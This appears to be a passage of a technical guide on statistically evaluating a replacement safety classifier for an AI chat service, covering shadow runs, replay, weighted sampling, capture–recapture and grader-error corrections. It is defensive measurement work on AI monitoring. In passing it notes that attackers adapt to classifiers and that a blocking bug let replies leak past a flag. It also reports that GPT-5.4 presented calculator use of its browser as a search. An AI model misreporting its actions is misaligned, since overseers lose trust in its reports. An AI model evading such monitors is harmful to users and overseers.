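Labeling a random sample from the "neither" cell instead would give a very unstable estimate of the new classifier's recall. A sample of 100,000 conversations would contain no harmful ones 95% of the time, and the staff would then estimate recall at about 95%. If the sample contained one, they would scale it up to about 100 harmful conversations in the whole cell, and their estimate would drop to 46%.

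*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* shows the same problem in a simulated medical study. Each of five repetitions used the same underlying data and followed up only about 50 of 2,500 people with low test results. Between 0 and 4 of those followed up had the disease each time, and the corrected estimate of the test's accuracy ranged from 0.55, barely better than guessing, to 0.85.

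The plan's guardrail for misses is a difference in percentage points, which also depends on the total number of harmful conversations. The staff can safely divide by the 95 harmful conversations that at least one classifier flagged. Any that both classifiers missed would increase the total and shrink the difference, so a classifier that passes the guardrail this way would also pass with a full count. This shortcut doesn't work for a fixed minimum, such as 75% recall.

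### Anthropic's shadow run

The trial of Anthropic's production system was a shadow run on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. The system escalated about 5.5% of traffic and flagged 0.05%, so it cleared roughly 109 of every 110 escalated cases. Because this was a shadow run, the 0.05% must be the share of queries that the system would have refused.

Cunningham and colleagues also give production refusal rates for three earlier systems.

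| System | Model guarded in attack tests | Production refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Separate request and reply classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 0.036% |
| Production system (probe first) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.050% |

The rates in the last column don't come from the same traffic, so they don't reliably rank the systems. An appendix describes them as refusal rates from the first week after deployment, which would be a different week for each system. For the production system, the main text instead cites the December shadow run. The guarded models differ too. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the difference between Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4 hardly affects their comparison, but their argument is about resistance to attack and doesn't cover how often ordinary users ask about chemistry.

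The production system's rate is 39% higher than the two-stage classifier's. The production system may be stricter, or Sonnet 4.5's users may have sent more borderline requests that December. Running the two-stage classifier in shadow on the same traffic would have shown which explanation was right and which conversations the two systems disagreed about.

Traffic can easily change enough to distort a before-and-after comparison of classifiers. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tracked how often OpenAI's models misbehaved in ChatGPT. For a typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more while a single model was in use than it did from one model to the next. Some of that variation may come from adjustments OpenAI made after release, but those would distort the comparison too.

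Anthropic also describes the 0.05% as an 87% drop from the 0.38% of its original classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measured that older figure as the increase in refusals on 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai, the company's chat service, or about 19 conversations. Those classifiers guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and covered only chemical weapons, while the new system also covers biological, radiological and nuclear ones. The new system probably refuses much less, but the 87% compares two different measurements on different traffic.

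### Replaying stored conversations

The staff can also replay stored conversations through the new classifier. This is easier to set up than copying live traffic and can be repeated for every candidate. The replay can include old conversations that investigators have since confirmed as harmful. But the stored version may lack something that the live classifier saw, such as an attached file or the internal activations that a probe reads. Privacy rules also prevent conversations from some products from being stored, and people with something to hide may prefer those products.

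Replay is harder when the guarded model is also changing, because the new model will write different replies. OpenAI's method for this situation, Deployment Simulation, tests new models instead of classifiers. Williams and colleagues take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. A language model then grades each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or lying about using a tool. After release, the same grader checks real traffic so the team can see how accurate its forecasts were.

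The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four models, dating from August 2025 to March 2026. The team registered its forecasts for one model, GPT-5.4, on March 6, before release. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20, when the model was already in use. The new forecasts were therefore not pre-release predictions, but nobody on the team looked at the results until the next day, so the outcomes couldn't have influenced them.

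According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be estimated at about 7 or 15. The worst errors were far larger. For example, GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search, and it did so 21 times as often as the simulation predicted.

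Forecasts of direction were more accurate. The team compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing test, a set of prompts that had caused trouble before. In 13 cases, a type of disallowed content became at least 1.5 times more or less common. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them and the existing test in 7. Three of the existing test's six failures involved extremism, where it found no unsafe replies from any model and so predicted no change. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 and the existing test in 7 of 10, a much smaller gap. Most of the cases also come from releases that the team analysed in retrospect.

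For GPT-5.4, a cruder forecast that assumed no change from the previous model did about as well overall as the simulation. The simulation was better mainly where rates had changed a lot, and was more accurate in 8 of 11 such categories.

OpenAI puts the method's lower limit at about one case in 200,000 messages. Misses on the invented service are rarer than that under either classifier, so a simulation of that size would probably contain none. The limit comes from the sample size. Scoring stored text with a classifier usually takes much less compute than generating new replies with a large model, so the staff could replay several full days and then label the cases where the classifiers disagree.

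The method works least well for agents that use tools. An agent's next step may depend on files or websites that have since changed, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the tools' responses. When a judge model had to pick the real session from a pair, it chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. That rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the simulator had the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only access to outside services. This is encouraging, but the team used only internal coding sessions for which it had the complete code, and few outside products have records that good.

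Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, ran the simulation on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents than for the rest. OpenAI still uses the method for agents, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section of forecasts based on simulated internal coding traffic.

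A classifier replacement avoids most of this trouble if the guarded model stays the same, because the tools' responses are already in the stored sessions. One check by Williams and colleagues is still useful. To find the source of their errors, they also simulated GPT-5.4 on its own conversations, where a perfect simulation would have matched the real rates. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the production system, not from changes in what users asked. The staff of the invented service can do the same by replaying the old classifier. If it flagged 40,000 conversations live but flags only 37,000 of the same conversations in replay, they should fix the replay before trusting its results for the new classifier.

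### What neither method shows

*Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (2026) allows a new model to move straight into full production after a shadow run. This would be rash for a safety classifier, because some of the most important effects begin only when its decisions take effect.

A shadow run can't show how users would respond to the new classifier. Each day, it would flag conversations from 4,000 people whom the old classifier doesn't flag. In the shadow run those people get their answers as usual, so the log doesn't show how many would appeal, rephrase or leave. The log also contains reactions to the old classifier's blocks. If 30% of blocked users try again in a new conversation, about 10,200 of the day's conversations exist only because the old classifier blocked someone whom the new one would have let through. The new classifier scores those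 conversations too, although most of them would disappear after the switch.

The old classifier also cuts conversations short. If it stops a reply after two sentences, the new classifier never receives the third, which might have triggered a flag, and the conversation goes in the old-only cell. If the new classifier would have caught two of the five harmful conversations in that cell a little later, the true split is 15 against 3 instead of 15 against 5. The same effect hides some of the new classifier's false positives, so it looks worse at catching harm and better at avoiding false positives than it is. The staff could have the model finish a sample of the blocked replies in private and score the complete text, but they still wouldn't know what the user would have written next.

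Attackers bias the comparison in the new classifier's favour. The harmful conversations in the log come from people trying to get past the old classifier, and anyone who had found a wording that worked had no reason to change it. The new classifier may catch that wording easily because nobody wrote it with the new classifier in mind, which probably explains some of the 15 harmful conversations that only the new classifier flags. As Cunningham and colleagues note, attackers typically develop new methods once a defence starts to work, but they can't react to a classifier in shadow because it doesn't block anything. The new classifier's 90% recall may therefore start to fall soon after release. Hiring people to attack it before release can provide some evidence of how well it will hold up.

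A shadow run also leaves the blocking mechanism untested. Sharma and colleagues describe a failure of this mechanism in a public contest to break Anthropic's original classifiers. The classifier flagged the replies to one entry, but a bug let the attacker receive up to 128 more tokens after the flag, so the entry seemed to have defeated the classifiers completely. A shadow log would have recorded all those replies as caught.

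## Choosing which conversations to label

A shadow run sorts every conversation into one of four cells, but the staff still have to find out which conversations are harmful. Suppose they can label 5,000 conversations a day for two weeks, or 70,000 in total. Each day's labeling would take 25 reviewers reading 200 conversations each, or a language model could do the grading.

The simplest plan is to label conversations drawn at random from all traffic. With one harmful conversation in 100,000, the 70,000 labels would contain about 0.7 harmful conversations, and about half the time they would contain none. Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, show how the cost grows as harm gets rarer. To estimate a recall of R with a standard error of w when prevalence is ε, random sampling needs about this many labels:

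N = R(1 − R) / (w² ε)

For the old classifier's recall of 80% and a standard error of 5 percentage points, N is 6.4 million. Labeling that many conversations at 5,000 a day would take three and a half years.

### Unequal chances and how to correct for them

The staff can do much better by giving suspicious conversations a higher chance of selection. One way is stratified sampling, which divides the traffic into groups (strata) and draws a chosen number of conversations from each. The four cells can serve as the strata. Another way is to set each conversation's chance of selection using a classifier's risk score.

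Both methods put far more harmful conversations in the sample than in ordinary traffic, so the raw share of harmful labels means nothing. The correction is to count each harmful conversation in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. If the staff label one in 17 conversations in a cell, each harmful one they find stands for 17. The general form is the Hansen–Hurwitz estimator. With m draws, where pᵢ is the chance that a single draw picks conversation i, and yᵢ is 1 if that conversation is harmful and 0 if not, the estimated number of harmful conversations is:

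T = (1/m) × Σ yᵢ / pᵢ

A harmful conversation comes up in a share pᵢ of draws and adds 1/pᵢ each time, so on average it adds exactly 1, whatever pᵢ is. The estimated variance is:

Var(T) = Σ (yᵢ/pᵢ − T)² / (m(m − 1))

Within a cell, every conversation has the same chance of selection, which simplifies both formulas. If staff label n of the cell's N conversations and find k harmful ones, the estimate is k × N/n. When harm is rare, the variance is close to k × (N/n)². An estimate based on a few harmful conversations with large weights is therefore much noisier than one based on many with small weights.

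These formulas work only if the staff know each conversation's chance of selection, so the service should store that probability with every sampled conversation. A reviewer who picks conversations that look interesting may find plenty of harm, but the staff can't use those findings to estimate how much harm there is across all traffic.

### Spending the labels on disagreements

The difference between the two classifiers' catches depends only on the disagreement set. Suppose the staff label 2,000 conversations a day from each of its two cells and 1,000 from the "neither" cell. The average result after two weeks would be:

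| Two weeks | Only the new classifier flags | Only the old classifier flags |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 56,000 | 476,000 |
| Labelled | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| Weight of each find | 2 | 17 |
| Harmful conversations found | 105 | 4.1 |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 210 | 70 |
| Variance | 105 × 2² = 420 | 4.1 × 17² ≈ 1,190 |

The new classifier catches an estimated 210 − 70 = 140 more harmful conversations, or 10 more a day. The standard error is √(420 + 1,190), or about 40, which is 2.9 a day. The gain is about 3.5 standard errors above zero, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.4 to 15.6 a day. Because the whole interval is above zero, the new classifier also passes the guardrail for misses. Random sampling from all traffic would need about 24 million labels for the same precision, which would take 13 years.

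Nearly three quarters of the variance comes from the roughly four harmful conversations found in the old-only cell. If the sample had 7 there instead of 4, the estimated gain would drop to 6.5 a day, which is 1.8 standard errors from zero. A count of 7 or more would occur by chance about one time in eight. If the grader mistook one harmless conversation in that cell for a harmful one, the estimate would also count that mistake 17 times.

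The split between the two cells affects the precision:

| Labels a day, new-only and old-only | How the staff divide the labels | Standard errors from zero |
|---|---|---|
| 420 and 3,580 | In proportion to the size of each cell | 2.7 |
| 2,000 and 2,000 | Equally | 3.5 |
| 1,500 and 2,500 | Best possible | 3.6 |
| 3,000 and 1,000 | In proportion to the harm in each cell | 2.7 |

The best split makes a conversation's chance of selection proportional to the square root of the probability that it is harmful. A conversation in the new-only cell is about 25 times as likely to be harmful as one in the old-only cell, so it should be about five times as likely to be selected. Making selection proportional to the probability itself puts too few labels in the old-only cell and is no better than giving every conversation the same chance.

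The staff can't calculate the best split beforehand because it depends on how much harm each cell contains. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) make this point about deployed classifiers in general in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, and instead divide labels in proportion to cell size. On the invented service, an equal split is a safer guess because it comes close to the best result.

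*Active Comparison of Prediction Models*, by Sawade, Landwehr and Scheffer, derives the sampling plan most likely to show which of two models, such as a current model and a challenger, makes fewer errors. When nothing is known about the true labels, the plan reduces to random sampling from the cases where the models disagree. In the paper's experiments with two models, the full method needed 70% to 90% fewer labels than random sampling from all cases, and sampling randomly from the disagreements did nearly as well. But the paper's main results for classifiers treat every error as equally bad, so on the invented service the method would mostly measure false positives, which the staff can already estimate from the flag counts.

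### Pinterest's daily samples

Pinterest, the image-sharing platform, has run a risk-weighted sampling system every day for more than a year. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how it estimates the share of views that go to content breaking a given policy. Each item (usually an image post) gets a weight:

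w = Cᵛ × (sᵞ + ε)

C is the number of views the item received that day, and s is a risk score from Pinterest's existing safety models. The exponents ν and γ control how strongly views and risk affect selection. In production both are 1, so an item with twice the views or twice the score has about twice the chance of selection. The small constant ε keeps that chance above zero even for items with the lowest scores. Items with no score yet get a substitute value, such as the day's median score.

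A language model then labels the sample, at about a twentieth of the cost of human review. The system calculates prevalence by dividing the weighted views of violating items by the weighted views of all sampled items. One daily sample also yields estimates for each country or part of the site, because the system stores how many of an item's views came from each. The invented service's staff could produce estimates for each language and product in the same way.

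Weighting by both risk and views, instead of views alone, raised the share of violating items in the sample by factors of 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 in three policy areas. Pinterest keeps its prevalence figures confidential, so Dobi and colleagues used a simulation to show how adding risk to the weighting affects precision. They created 300,000 items, of which 0.5% broke the rules, and drew 10,000 labels in each of 500 trials.

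| Risk exponent γ | Width of the 95% interval | Violating items in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (views only) | Baseline | 0.5% |
| 1 | 46% narrower than baseline | 1.9% |
| 2 | About 15% narrower than at γ = 1 | Not stated |
| 4 | 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1 | 20% |

The narrowing at γ = 1 is about what 3.4 times as many labels would give. At γ = 4 the sample contains more violating items than at any other setting, yet the estimate is worse than with no risk weighting. This is because a few violating items with low scores get into the sample despite their tiny chances of selection, and their huge weights dominate the estimate.

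An exponent of 1 worked well here, even though one half is the best exponent when the score is a true probability of harm. The raw scores in the simulation rise much more slowly than the actual chance that an item breaks the rules, so they need a larger exponent. The staff would have to test a few exponents on their own scores, and Dobi and colleagues recommend the smallest one that finds enough violating items.

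#### Effective sample size

Dobi and colleagues track the problem of large weights with effective sample size. For labels with weights a₁, a₂ and so on, it is:

ESS = (Σ aᵢ)² / Σ aᵢ²

If all weights are equal, the effective sample size is the actual number of labels. At γ = 4 it fell to about 1% of that number, so 10,000 labels had an effective size of about 100.

The measure only shows how uneven the weights are. By this formula, the staff's 56,000 labels from the disagreement set have an effective sample size of about 34,500. But the weights are uneven because more of the labels went where harm is common, and this makes the result more precise than 56,000 random labels from the same set would. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) uses the same name for a different quantity, the number of random labels that would give equal accuracy. By that definition,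 the effective sample size is about 92,500. Anyone reading "effective sample size" on a dashboard should check which definition it uses, and also look at the number of harmful conversations found.

#### How small a change Pinterest can detect

The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true change that a test of a given size would usually find. Pinterest's figures are for a comparison between two weekly averages, with an 80% chance of detecting a change of that size.

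| Policy area | Labels a day | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50,000 | 6.0% of the average |
| B | 100,000 | 6.5% |
| C | 10,000 | 5.0% |

The smallest detectable change is lowest in the area with the fewest labels, because the areas also differ in prevalence and in the quality of their risk scores. Dobi and colleagues call their formula for this change a best case because it assumes that errors on different days are unrelated.

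The invented service can't expect anything similar. By that formula, detecting a 5% change with 10,000 labels a day requires at least about 800 violating items in each daily sample, and the service has only 100 harmful conversations a day. Even if its staff labelled all 10 million conversations perfectly, chance variation from week to week would leave a minimum detectable effect of about 15%. The more useful part of Pinterest's system for the staff is its method of drawing and weighting the sample, which they can apply to conversations on which the two classifiers disagree.

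### What happens when the risk score is poor

A poor risk score widens the confidence interval but doesn't bias the estimate. Suppose the score wrongly rates a harmful conversation as very safe, so the conversation has a one in 50,000 chance of being selected. It will almost never be in the sample, but when it is, it counts as 50,000 conversations. Over many samples, the rare large overestimates balance the frequent small underestimates.

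Dobi and colleagues tested this by making the simulated risk scores worse while keeping the true labels the same. The interval became 27% wider with moderately worse scores and 63% wider with much worse scores. The average error stayed below 0.3% of the true value throughout. The loss of precision could be detected from the number of violating items in the sample, which fell by more than half with the much worse scores, but not from the formula for effective sample size, because the weights were about as uneven as before.

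Errors in the estimate balance out over many samples, but this doesn't help a team that draws only one. When harm is rare and the score is poor, that sample will most likely contain none of the heavily weighted conversations, so the estimate will be too low and its confidence interval too narrow.

If some conversations have no chance of being selected, the estimate will be wrong even when averaged over many samples. This could easily happen by accident, for instance if the staff sampled only conversations with a score above 0.01, or dropped those on which the new classifier timed out. Every harmful conversation in the excluded group would count as zero, however many labels they bought. *Streaming Model Cascades for Semantic SQL* (2026), which covers database queries that rely on language models, prevents this by mixing risk-weighted sampling with some uniform sampling, which gives every record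 a minimum chance of selection. If the invented service drew 10% of its sample uniformly from all traffic, every conversation would have at least a tenth of the chance it would have if all draws were uniform.

If the staff use the new classifier's score to choose conversations, the sample will contain few of the errors they most want to find, because the conversations that the classifier misses have low scores almost by definition. Using the higher of the two classifiers' scores is better, and using a score from a separate model may be better still.

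Li and colleagues show that a poor score can make weighted sampling worse than random sampling. They estimated a presidential candidate's approval rate from survey data, collecting more labels where a model trained on very little data was least certain. This gave a smaller effective sample size than choosing people at random. They propose mixing the two methods and estimating from the data how much of each to use. With enough data, the mixture is never less precise than random sampling.

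Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, at Amazon, combine the two approaches by dividing cases into strata and sampling by score within each. On a small set of breast cancer data, the combination was 1.65 times as efficient as random sampling, while sampling by score alone was slightly worse than random. On one set of handwritten digits, sampling by score alone was 3.4 times as efficient as random sampling, and the combination was 2.2 times as efficient. The lowest error rate in any of their datasets was 0.44%, hundreds of times the prevalence on the invented service, so the sizes of these gains may not carry over.

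Some methods adjust the sampling as labels arrive. Marchant and Rubinstein's method re-estimates after each batch which items are most worth labelling, and it matched or beat the alternatives in six of seven tests. Such methods depend on the first labels to guide later sampling, but on this service the first few thousand from the old-only cell might include no harmful conversations. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) recommends comparing any adaptive method with a plain stratified sample that uses the same scores, and counting the pilot labels in the adaptive method's total. If the staff used 10,000 labels on a pilot, the adaptive plan would have to beat a stratified sample that used all 70,000.

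### The "neither" cell

The 14,000 conversations labeled from the "neither" cell would include about 0.007 harmful ones on average, so the staff will almost certainly find none. That result would show, with 95% confidence, only that the harmful rate is at most about 3 in 14,000. In a cell this size, that rate would mean 2,100 harmful conversations a day, while the true number is 5.

These labels are still worth collecting because they can reveal a large, unexpected problem. If a new jailbreak that both classifiers missed spread to 5,000 conversations a day, the sample would contain about seven of them. The staff would then know that something was badly wrong, even though the comparison of the two classifiers on the disagreement set would not change.

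A risk score can help with part of the cell. Suppose the cell's 10,000 highest-scoring conversations each day, those just below a threshold, contain 3 of the 5 harmful ones. If 900 of the 1,000 daily labels go to this slice, the staff will find about four harmful conversations in two weeks, and can estimate that the slice contains 3 a day with a standard error of 1.5. But only 100 labels a day remain for the other 9.9 million conversations. If the staff find nothing harmful there, they can conclude only that those conversations include fewer than about 21,000 harmful ones a day, a limit ten times as high as before. They should report the two parts separately, because a combined estimate would be far less precise than the one for the slice.

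Searching for conversations that resemble known misses tends to find more of what the staff already know about. Silcock and Löwe (2026), in *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, studied a related problem in training classifiers to find rare kinds of text. They began with labelled examples that left out some subgroups of the target class, then compared eight strategies for choosing what to label next. On a hate-speech dataset, strategies that chose the texts the model classified with the least confidence found fewer of the omitted subgroups than random sampling did. A strategy that chose texts unlike those already labelled found 55% of the omitted subgroups, but overall scores did not reflect the differences between strategies.

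### Estimating shared misses from the overlap

Capture–recapture can estimate how many harmful conversations both classifiers miss, even if nobody finds any of those conversations. Ecologists developed it to count wild animals. They catch and mark some fish in a lake, release them, and later catch a second batch. If a tenth of the second batch have marks, the first batch was probably about a tenth of all the fish.

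Each classifier's correct flags work like one catch. The new classifier catches 75 of the 80 harmful conversations that the old one catches. If it catches the same share of all harmful conversations, the total is 90 × 80/75 = 96, which is one more than the 95 that at least one classifier flags. There is a shortcut for the number that both miss:

(new only × old only) / both = 15 × 5 / 75 = 1

The true number is 5. The estimate is too low because requests that get past one classifier are more likely to get past the other. The new classifier catches 75 of the 80 requests that the old one catches (94%), but only 15 of the 20 that the old one misses (75%). The calculation assumes that these two rates are equal.

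The size of the shortfall depends on the odds ratio, which measures how strongly the two classifiers' catches go together. When the old classifier catches a conversation, the odds that the new one does too are 75 to 5, or 15 to 1. When the old one misses, the odds are 15 to 5, or 3 to 1. The odds ratio is therefore 5, and multiplying the estimate of 1 by 5 gives the true number. But calculating the ratio requires knowing how many harmful conversations are in the "neither" cell. Every row below fits the same 75, 15 and 5 perfectly:

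| Odds ratio | Missed by both | Old classifier's recall | New classifier's recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (independent) | 1 | 83% | 94% |
| 5 (the true value) | 5 | 80% | 90% |
| 20 | 20 | 70% | 78% |
| 95 | 95 | 42% | 47% |

Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021), in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, show that this is true of capture–recapture in general. Every estimate depends on an assumption about the unseen cases that the data can't test, and assumptions that fit the data equally well can give arbitrarily different totals. They advise publishing no estimate if nobody can justify the assumption. Independence is very hard to justify for two safety classifiers, so the staff should treat 1 as a probable minimum.

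Very different models can miss the same examples. *Prior-matched evaluation of operational Earth-observation classifiers* (2026) tested classifiers that look for underwater waves in satellite radar images. The chosen model, trained five times from different random starting points, missed the same 106 confirmed examples every time. Every model tested missed 34 of them, whatever its type, training method or starting point. A third classifier added to the invented service could therefore fail to reveal many of the conversations that the first two both miss.

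The independence assumption is safe if one of the two sources is a random sample. *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (Doerfler, Mao and colleagues, 2025) uses this design to count cancer recurrences around Atlanta. It combines hospital reports, which need not be representative, with a random sample of 200 patients whose records reviewers check. The simplest estimate divides the number of cases found only in the sample by the probability of selection, then adds the number of cases in the reports. *A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (2022) requires that selection for the sample neither affect nor depend on who appears in the other source.

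On the invented service, the staff would estimate the daily total of harmful conversations by scaling up the number found in the random "neither" sample and adding it to the 95 already known. The estimate is unbiased, but harm is too rare for it to be useful.

### Misses that come from outside the classifiers

User reports and account investigations can reveal harmful conversations that neither classifier flagged, and even a fairly small number can be informative. Suppose that over 100 days, users report 40 conversations that the old classifier missed and that reviewers confirm are harmful. The staff check the shadow log and find that the new classifier flagged 30 of them, or 75%. They already estimate that the new classifier catches 15 of the old one's misses each day. If those 15 are 75% of the total, the old classifier misses 20 a day, and the new one also misses 5 of those.

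With only 40 reports, the 95% interval for that share is about 62% to 88%, so the number that both miss could be from 2 to 9 a day. The new classifier's recall would then be between about 86% and 93%, a much narrower range than the random sample gives. This range does not include the uncertainty in the estimate of 15, which is smaller.

The calculation uses only the old classifier's misses because user reports include too few of its catches. The old classifier still blocks conversations during a shadow run, and users can't report abusive replies they never receive. Estimating its recall from all reports would therefore give a figure that is much too low.

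A harder assumption to justify is that users are as likely to report harm that both classifiers miss as harm that only the old one misses. This may be reasonable for abusive replies, but an estimate based on reports of abuse doesn't measure how well either classifier catches requests for help with weapons, which users rarely report. Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between prevalence on Pinterest and confirmed user reports.

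*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) shows that a third source can help a lot but can also fail badly. It estimated how many actions by AI agents were missing from incomplete logs. Two kinds of log came from monitoring software that Theodoro shut down and restarted during each run. The third source was a record of what the agents had changed by the end. With all three sources, the 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs (another 23 runs had failed integrity checks). With only the two kinds of log, the interval contained the true number in 10 runs.

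In a separate simulation, Theodoro made the logs lose a fifth more of the actions that the third source couldn't see. The interval then contained the true number only 19% of the time, although it was barely wider than before. The equivalent on the invented service would be a kind of harm that both classifiers often miss and users rarely report. The estimate would be too low, and no one could tell that from the numbers.

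Account investigations that start with a flag make recall look too high. Suppose a classifier catches half of all harmful conversations, each attacker has two, and investigators open every account with at least one flag. They will open three quarters of the attackers' accounts and find that the classifier caught two thirds of the harmful conversations in them, because the attackers it missed both times never appear in the data. Staff should record how each investigation began and estimate recall only from those that no classifier prompted.

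## Correcting for mistakes in the labels

The estimates so far assume that every label is correct. Suppose instead that a language model grades the whole disagreement set, 38,000 conversations a day. It marks 90% of harmful conversations as harmful (its sensitivity) and wrongly marks 1% of harmless ones (its false-positive rate). That sounds like a good grader, but it reverses the result:

| Per day | Only the old classifier flags | Only the new classifier flags |
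|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 34,000 | 4,000 |
| Truly harmful | 5 | 15 |
| Harmful and marked by the grader | 4.5 | 13.5 |
| Harmless but marked by the grader | 340 | 40 |
| Total marked | 344 | 53 |

The new classifier actually catches 10 more harmful conversations a day than the old one, but by the grader's count it catches 291 fewer. More data would make the staff more confident in this wrong result, which after two weeks would be more than 50 standard errors from zero.

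### Why false alarms matter more than missed harm

The grader's misses hardly affect this result. With perfect sensitivity, the new classifier would still seem to lose by 290 a day. The trouble comes from the 1% false-positive rate, because the old-only cell gives the grader 30,010 more harmless conversations to get wrong. The new classifier's apparent lead is:

0.9 × 10 − (false-positive rate) × 30,010

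This is above zero only if the grader wrongly marks fewer than about one harmless conversation in 3,300.

Dobi and colleagues give a general formula for the relative error in measured prevalence, which is about f/θ − (1 − r + f), where θ is the true prevalence, r is the grader's sensitivity and f is its false-positive rate. Missed harm can lower the estimate by at most 100%, but the false-positive term f/θ grows without limit as harm gets rarer. When one item in 1,000 breaks the rules, a false-positive rate of one in 1,000 means about half of the flagged items are false alarms.

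Running the grader three times and taking the majority verdict has limited benefit because the same model tends to repeat its mistakes on the same conversation. If its mistakes were independent, the false-positive rate would fall from 1% to 0.03%, and the new classifier would come out ahead by about one conversation a day.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If the staff know how often the grader is wrong, they can work backwards to the true number. Suppose a cell has N conversations, of which H are harmful, and the grader marks M. The marks consist of correct ones and false alarms:

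M = rH + f(N − H)

Solving for H gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which comes from medical screening:

H = (M − fN) / (r − f)

For the old-only cell, this is (344.45 − 340) / 0.89 = 5. For the new-only cell, it is (53.35 − 40) / 0.89 = 15. Both are exactly right, but only because the calculation uses the true error rates. Here is what happens if the staff's figure for the false-positive rate is slightly off:

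| Assumed false-positive rate | Old-only harmful | New-only harmful | New classifier's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 43 | 19 | −24 |
| 1.0% (true) | 5 | 15 | 10 |
| 1.1% | −33 | 11 | 44 |

An error of a tenth of a percentage point in the false-positive rate moves the estimated gain by about 34 conversations a day, more than three times the true gain. To estimate the rate with a standard error that small, people would have to label about 9,900 harmless conversations. Getting the standard error of the estimated gain down to 3 conversations a day would take about 1.25 million, so it would be quicker for people to read all 532,000 conversations in the two-week disagreement set.

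Even knowing the error rates exactly wouldn't be enough, because the number of false alarms varies by chance from day to day. The lead would still have a standard error of nearly 6 a day after two weeks of grading every disagreement.

Negative counts like the one in the table also occur in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the correction to a grader that checks whether recommended items exist in a catalogue. For one catalogue, the grader's false-positive rate was estimated from only three examples, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

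The calculation also assumes that the grader has the same error rates in both cells. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example where this assumption made the estimate worse. Two language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, answered biology questions, and a third graded the answers. Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen. The raw grades gave a difference of −12.7 points, and a Rogan–Gladen correction with shared error rates gave −33 points, with a 95% confidence interval entirely below zero. The grader was hardly better than chance on Gemma's answers and considerably better on Qwen's. With separate error rates for each model, the estimate was close to zero, but the interval ran from −64 to +53 points.

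Fiedler recommends measuring the grader's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 on each system (specificity is the share of negatives that the grader leaves unmarked). If the two values clearly differ, using the same error rates for both systems isn't defensible. It can still be unsafe when the values are similar. On mathematics questions, the check found no clear difference, but the corrected estimate was still 9 points off and negative with high confidence.

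On the invented service, the two cells take the place of the two models. The grader's error rates could easily differ between the cells, since a different classifier flagged the conversations in each. Both cells probably also contain more borderline conversations than ordinary traffic does, so the grader's false-positive rate measured on random conversations would be too low for either cell.

### How Pinterest checks its grader

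Before launching a prevalence measurement, Pinterest compares its language model's labels with the majority vote of three human reviewers and goes ahead only if the differences are within limits set for that policy. After launch, people check a random subset of each day's sample. Dobi and colleagues select the items for these checks with the same selection probabilities as the main sample, because error rates from a convenient set of examples may not apply to what users see.

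The company also tested graders against labels settled by policy experts. In two policy areas, a vote of three language models scored 1.8 and 0.6 points below a single trained reviewer on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. A vote of three human reviewers scored 3.4 and 2.7 points above the single reviewer. Individual models varied much more, with recall in one area ranging from 14 points below the single reviewer's to 4 points above. Replacing the grader could therefore change the measured prevalence even if the actual amount of harm stayed the same.

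Dobi and colleagues normally publish the uncorrected figure. They apply the Rogan–Gladen correction when the estimated false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence, or when the gap between model and human labels approaches the smallest change they need to detect. This rule is sensible for a policy where violations are fairly common. In the old-only cell, the grader would stay below the one-tenth limit only if it wrongly marked fewer than one in about 68,000 harmless conversations. A false-positive rate of 1% is well above that limit, so the rule requires a correction, but the correction is far too imprecise to use.

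### Having people check what the grader marks

The staff can avoid most of this by using the grader to choose which conversations people read. The grader goes through the whole disagreement set and marks about 398 conversations a day, which two reviewers can read in full. If the reviewers label these correctly, they find 13.5 harmful conversations a day in the new-only cell and 4.5 in the old-only cell.

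Over two weeks, that comes to 189 against 63. The difference of 126 has a standard error of about 16, so it is nearly 8 standard errors from zero. The plan in the previous section reached 3.5 standard errors with 56,000 correct labels, while this one needs people to label only about 5,600. The estimated lead is 9 a day instead of 10 because the grader fails to pass on a tenth of the harm.

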